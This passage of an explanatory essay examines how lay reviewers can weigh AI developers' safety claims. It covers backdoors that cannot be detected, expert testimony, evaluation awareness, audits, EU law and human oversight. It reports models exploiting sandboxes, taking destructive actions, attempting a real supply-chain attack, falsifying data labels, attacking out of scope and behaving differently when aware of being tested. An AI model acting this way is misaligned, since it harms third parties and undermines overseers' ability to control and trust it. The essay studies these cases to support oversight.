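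Few reviewers could ask for this evidence today. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent out secure hardware but don't offer it through their main services for running language models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. It estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is more cautious because the systems for managing keys at that scale don't exist yet.

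Neither technology shows that a record is complete. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 3,000 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures. A developer who ran 20 batches would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could publish only that batch, with a valid proof for every reply. To prevent this, the reviewer can fix the number of runs in advance and choose the prompts after the developer has committed to the weights. Drawing lots for the prompts is enough, and it also stops the developer from training the model on them.

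### Why absence is different

A single run in which an agent disables its monitor proves that the agent can do it, but any number of runs without this behaviour would still leave open the possibility that an untried input triggers it. A trigger of five tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary could be any of 3.4 × 10²⁵ sequences, which would take about a billion years to try at a billion tests a second.

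Even a clever search can miss a backdoor. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier so that no feasible number of queries will reveal an input on which it behaves differently from the original. For some simple kinds of network, they showed that even a person with all the weights couldn't detect the backdoor. These results rule out a general test that would find every such backdoor, though they don't show that real models contain any.

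Evidence from inside the model is also limited, because a harmful mechanism could exist elsewhere in the network even if a detector finds nothing or a feature turns out not to matter. Attestation doesn't address whether such a mechanism exists. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that secure hardware runs whatever code it receives and an audit trail records whatever an agent does, but "none can verify that the agent's intent was legitimate".

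Mathematicians can prove that something doesn't exist. For example, they can prove with a short argument that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2, even though there are infinitely many fractions. The argument works because "fraction" and "multiplied" have exact definitions that apply to every case. "Harmful mechanism" has no such definition. Even for simple properties that do have one, proofs built from mechanisms don't yet work for a complete model that writes children's stories.

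A reviewer who is told that a model lacks some tendency can ask for a narrower claim. No current check can confirm that a model has no tendency to steal money, but the employer's technical staff can confirm that the agent has no password for the payment system. That is a fact about the agent's surroundings, so they can check it without knowing what happens inside the network. Such limits can fail, as when Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox. But a sandbox is ordinary software, so engineers can find the flaw, fix it and try the same exploit again.

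## When a reviewer must rely on experts

Reviewers can't check some claims about a model's internals themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". A reviewer can't repeat those analyses without the model's weights, and so has to decide whether to believe the people who did them.

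In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to believe one person over another when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and can't become an expert before having to decide. The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders how a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

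Another philosopher, John Hardwig, described lay people's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought this went too far. Jurors didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, someone who doesn't know an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think the reasons are good. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

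### Arguments without an opponent

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if a novice can tell too. In the browser-game example, the claim that the activations represented the missing test is esoteric, while the claim that the model had no tools for running code is exoteric because anyone can see this in the record. Conclusions about internals nearly always depend on some esoteric claims, so a reviewer can rarely accept them based on the argument alone.

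A debate can still provide indirect evidence of which expert knows more. A listener who can't follow the details can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, in which case the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

A safety report normally has no second expert, and its writers choose which objections to discuss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least divides its case into numbered claims, so critics can say exactly which one they reject. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model's aims differ from those its developer intended.) The report also lists limitations, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

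Outside commentators supply some of the missing opposition. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misalignment is low. But he objects to its decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Critics rarely have an outside figure like this to help them dispute a claim about a commercial model's activations.

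A board could recreate Goldman's debate by paying a researcher to argue against a finding and sending the objections to the developer. Board members could follow at least some of the exchange. For instance, Šekrst and Geld object that a state that seems to be a belief about being tested might only track artificial-looking prompts. A lay person can understand that objection and tell whether the developer answered it or changed the subject.

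### When a second opinion adds nothing

A reviewer might hope to settle the matter by counting experts. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this fails. Let H be the hypothesis that a model suspected a test, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing H. Hearing the first expert multiplies the odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

Hearing both multiplies the odds by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] · [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

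The second bracket is the contribution of the second expert, whose agreement is evidence for H only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who always agrees with a guru, whether H is true or false, adds no evidence, because both probabilities in the bracket are 1. Someone who agrees with the guru 40 per cent of the time in both cases also adds none.

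Suppose the first analyst reports a suspicion in 80 per cent of the cases where the model had one and in 20 per cent of the cases where it did not. If H had a 50 per cent probability beforehand, this analyst's report of a suspicion raises it to 80 per cent. The table shows the effect of a second analyst who agrees.

| How the second analyst works | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Probability of H after both |
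|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same tool on the same activations | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Uses the same tool, but looks for flaws in the first analyst's reasoning | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| Works separately, with a different and equally accurate method | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Much of the agreement about a network's internals is probably close to the top row. If a verbalizer falsely reports a suspicion in the model, ten researchers who read its output will all see the same false sentence.

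AI judges can share errors too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checks by two of the company's older models. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched Astra's written reasoning for thoughts about graders and monitors, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether simulated coding sessions looked real. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. These checks may well catch mistakes, but an official shouldn't count them as outside opinions.

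The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent unless they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often have the same influences. Reviewers of AI systems can at least ask which model, tool and data each expert used. In the case of the rigged calculator, a verbalizer and an attribution graph indicated the same source for the answer 491. The methods are different enough for the matching results to count as evidence, although researchers at the same company used both.

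### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. People who award a degree or licence certify that its holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is less reassuring if those methods are in doubt. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of mental-health professionals, who had plenty of credentials but whose expertise, Dawes argued, had weak scientific support.

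Researchers still disagree about how well tools for reading activations work, so a doctorate in interpretability mainly shows that its holder can use those tools competently. A hiring manager may be better off consulting a statistician, who doesn't need to know what a feature is to judge a test that compares pairs of applications differing only in postcode.

An expert's interests are easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap doesn't prove cheating, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

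An AI developer that publishes a safety report wants to sell the model. Often it also built the tool and wrote up the finding, so everyone who has handled the evidence has a stake in the result. Goldman thinks biases across a field are even harder for novices to detect. If researchers who compete for funding routinely overstate their results to outsiders, their colleagues' agreement doesn't protect a reviewer from being misled.

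Admissions deserve more weight when they are awkward for the people making them. One example is the finding, mostly by Anthropic's own researchers, that verbalizers did not help AI judges. Another is OpenAI's admission that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

Outside evaluators have interests as well. METR (2026) discloses that it evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR has no fee to lose, but it still needs the company's permission to test the next unreleased model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also depended on Anthropic's decision for access. Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, although it had taken part in testing earlier Anthropic models (Kelly, 2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2, published two months later, has a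 section on the institute's tests.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. In 2001, hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that the person knows something they don't. They can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether the car runs afterwards. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others.

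No one will ever be able to check a claim about what a model was aware of, such as whether Mythos 5 knew that its actions were transgressive, just by looking. But an expert on internals can build a track record on claims about behaviour, which do become checkable, by writing down forecasts before an experiment or taking blind tests on planted behaviours.

The tools have had only modest success so far, even on planted behaviours. Amodei set a 2027 goal for interpretability, so we will soon be able to judge how well he forecast its progress.

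Goldman notes that jurors can't research an expert witness's past during a trial. Officials have more time, and could ask developers to file forecasts before each release and keep the results. But a good record with one model may not carry over to its successor, particularly if the tool has to be retrained.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees with him that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, and argues for giving up on the problem altogether. A reviewer of an AI system can often replace the disputed claim with one that somebody can test instead. For example, an official can't find out whether Mythos 5 is aware of transgressing, but can ask for a test of whether it stops when its instructions explicitly forbid the action.

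### What recent safety reports give an outsider

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports internal evidence as a percentage. The blogger cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means the tools showed no awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence was weak or the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the tools' output linked the awareness to a particular choice.

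Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The rubric is clear enough for a lay reader, and the rise is informative if Anthropic used the same procedure each time. But cheema complains of confusing wording and incomplete results, and says the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

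Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model misbehaved in 1 per cent of all transcripts. If awareness made no difference, 1 per cent would also be the best estimate of how often it misbehaves when it is unaware. But if it never misbehaved in the 43 per cent of transcripts with high awareness scores, all of the misbehaviour came from the other 57 per cent, where the rate was 1/0.57, or about 1.8 per cent. The true rate when the model is unaware could be higher still if the tools missed some awareness.

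A score of 6 or more also implies that awareness affected what the model did. If the investigator only read activations and didn't change them, the results from CHIVE are a reason for caution about that causal claim. An official could ask Anthropic how often the judge gives high scores to real conversations, and whether suppressing the awareness changed the choices in question.

Outside evaluators of the latest models have mostly described other kinds of evidence. The table gives three examples from the reports on Mythos 5.2 and Astra.

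| Evaluator and model | Access or set-up | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Mythos 5.2 | Access through Anthropic's programming interface, plus some information from the company | A substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers |
| Apollo Research, Astra | Three days of testing, two of them with the model's written reasoning visible | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task |
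| UK AI Security Institute, Astra | Simulated hacking tests, with the model's written reasoning visible | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly |

An official can understand these findings without knowing anything about features, but the findings also have limits. In 20,000 further runs, Apollo's prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra gave no false labels. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate under those conditions below 0.015 per cent. But Astra's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

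Developers may also add caveats after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it expanded the alignment section to explain that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A board member reading a saved copy of the original would not see the longer explanation.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from a model's behaviour and written reasoning. During a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently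 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

This seems to support Anthropic's claim that the model is aware of transgressing, but the written belief that the targets were simulated suggests otherwise. Both could be true of different runs, or even of the same run. Either way, the institute advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

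Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's internal measurements on Mythos 5.2, but they can test similar methods on open models. Lek and colleagues did this with the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released, and found that most claims in the tools' output had no support in the text. An official can learn from such results how often this kind of tool errs on smaller models, but can't use them to confirm or refute a particular finding about Mythos. The tools for Anthropic's own models may also be more accurate.

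Auditors can also examine the reports instead of the models, which requires no model access. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, including systems that filter job applications. The table summarises four of its articles that matter to reviewers.

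| Article | Main requirement | Consequence for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log relevant events automatically | The reviewer gets a record, with no general right to stored activations |
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks | The reviewer can demand documented limits and error rates |
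| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and can disregard its output or stop it | The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do |
| 86 | An organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it significantly affects, if that person asks | A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation |

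None of these articles requires the person overseeing a system to understand its network, but under Article 14 overseers should be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires employers and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and appears to have kept its August 2026 date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were also postponed, so applicants may struggle to use it before December 2027.

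People already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, if a decision about them is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result.

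The court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not learn from either why they got their result. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

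That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test on one person's case. An attribution graph with 55 nodes would probably fail the court's standard. A sentence like "we would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two years longer" might meet it, and the agency could test whether it was true by running the credit check again with that change.

The customer would still have to trust the agency's answer. The court said that if a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Those officials or judges can check the explanation, but they may need their own expert to do so.

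### Outside audits in the United States

Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to have annual independent audits from 2028. It was the first US state to pass such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Their agreement implements a voluntary September accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before they know what standards to apply.

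An audit requirement, or a promise to hire an auditor, does not by itself give the auditor white-box access. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff, much as financial auditors do. To check a claim about a model's activations, the auditor would need access to the activations and preferably the ability to change them. A report could therefore contain both a clean audit opinion and a claim about the model's internals that the auditor never checked.

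Before relying on such an opinion, an official should find out whether the auditors could choose their own prompts, whether they had the weights, and whether the developer could edit their conclusions. The developer also normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and many countries try to limit it by legally requiring companies to change auditors periodically.

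### How well people correct machines

Experts can miss a machine's errors, although laws on human oversight assume that people will notice them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but still less than half the time (46 per cent) when it was wrong.

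Official oversight can be little more than a formality. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only about 0.6 per cent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The clerks had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors, so it is doubtful that they caught most of the program's errors, even if it made few.

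A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a more encouraging example. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match that information.

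Overseers have to avoid introducing errors as well as catch them. Suppose a model gets a share w of N decisions wrong, and an overseer corrects a share c of the wrong ones but spoils a share f of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions falls by

N · [w · c − (1 − w) · f]

If a hiring model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a manager corrects 40 per cent of those, the manager fixes 20 decisions. If the manager also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 right decisions, that adds 19 errors, so the review removes only one error overall. The more accurate the model is, the more carefully an overseer has to work to reduce errors at all.

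### Who answers for the mistake

There are reasons to require human oversight even if people are no better than machines on average. An overseer may know something that was missing from the input, as the hotline staff did. Someone with the authority to stop a system can limit the damage it does in an unfamiliar situation, and an applicant who thinks a decision is wrong can complain to a person. Requiring organisations to appoint overseers also gives them a reason to keep staff who could do the job without the machine.

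Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms often does harm. He reviewed 41 oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame the person who was supposed to supervise it. Green proposed that before agencies deploy an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

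Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The safety driver of one of Uber's self-driving test cars may be an example. The car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while the driver was looking away from the road. Investigators criticised the driver, but they also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

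Green's criticism is strongest where the overseer sees only the machine's output. A manager who sees only the word "low" and has 30 seconds to review it has no basis for disagreeing. Adding a sentence about a feature would help only if the manager could check it against the CV. The AI Act avoids some of the problem by requiring the provider to design a system that people can oversee and the employer to choose capable overseers. But a provider could satisfy an inspector by including an override button, even if nobody ever used it.

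Employers can test whether their overseers can do the job. Airport security scanners add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors track how many the screeners find. In the same way, an employer could add applications with known errors to a manager's queue, then count how many errors the manager corrects and how many sound decisions the manager overturns.
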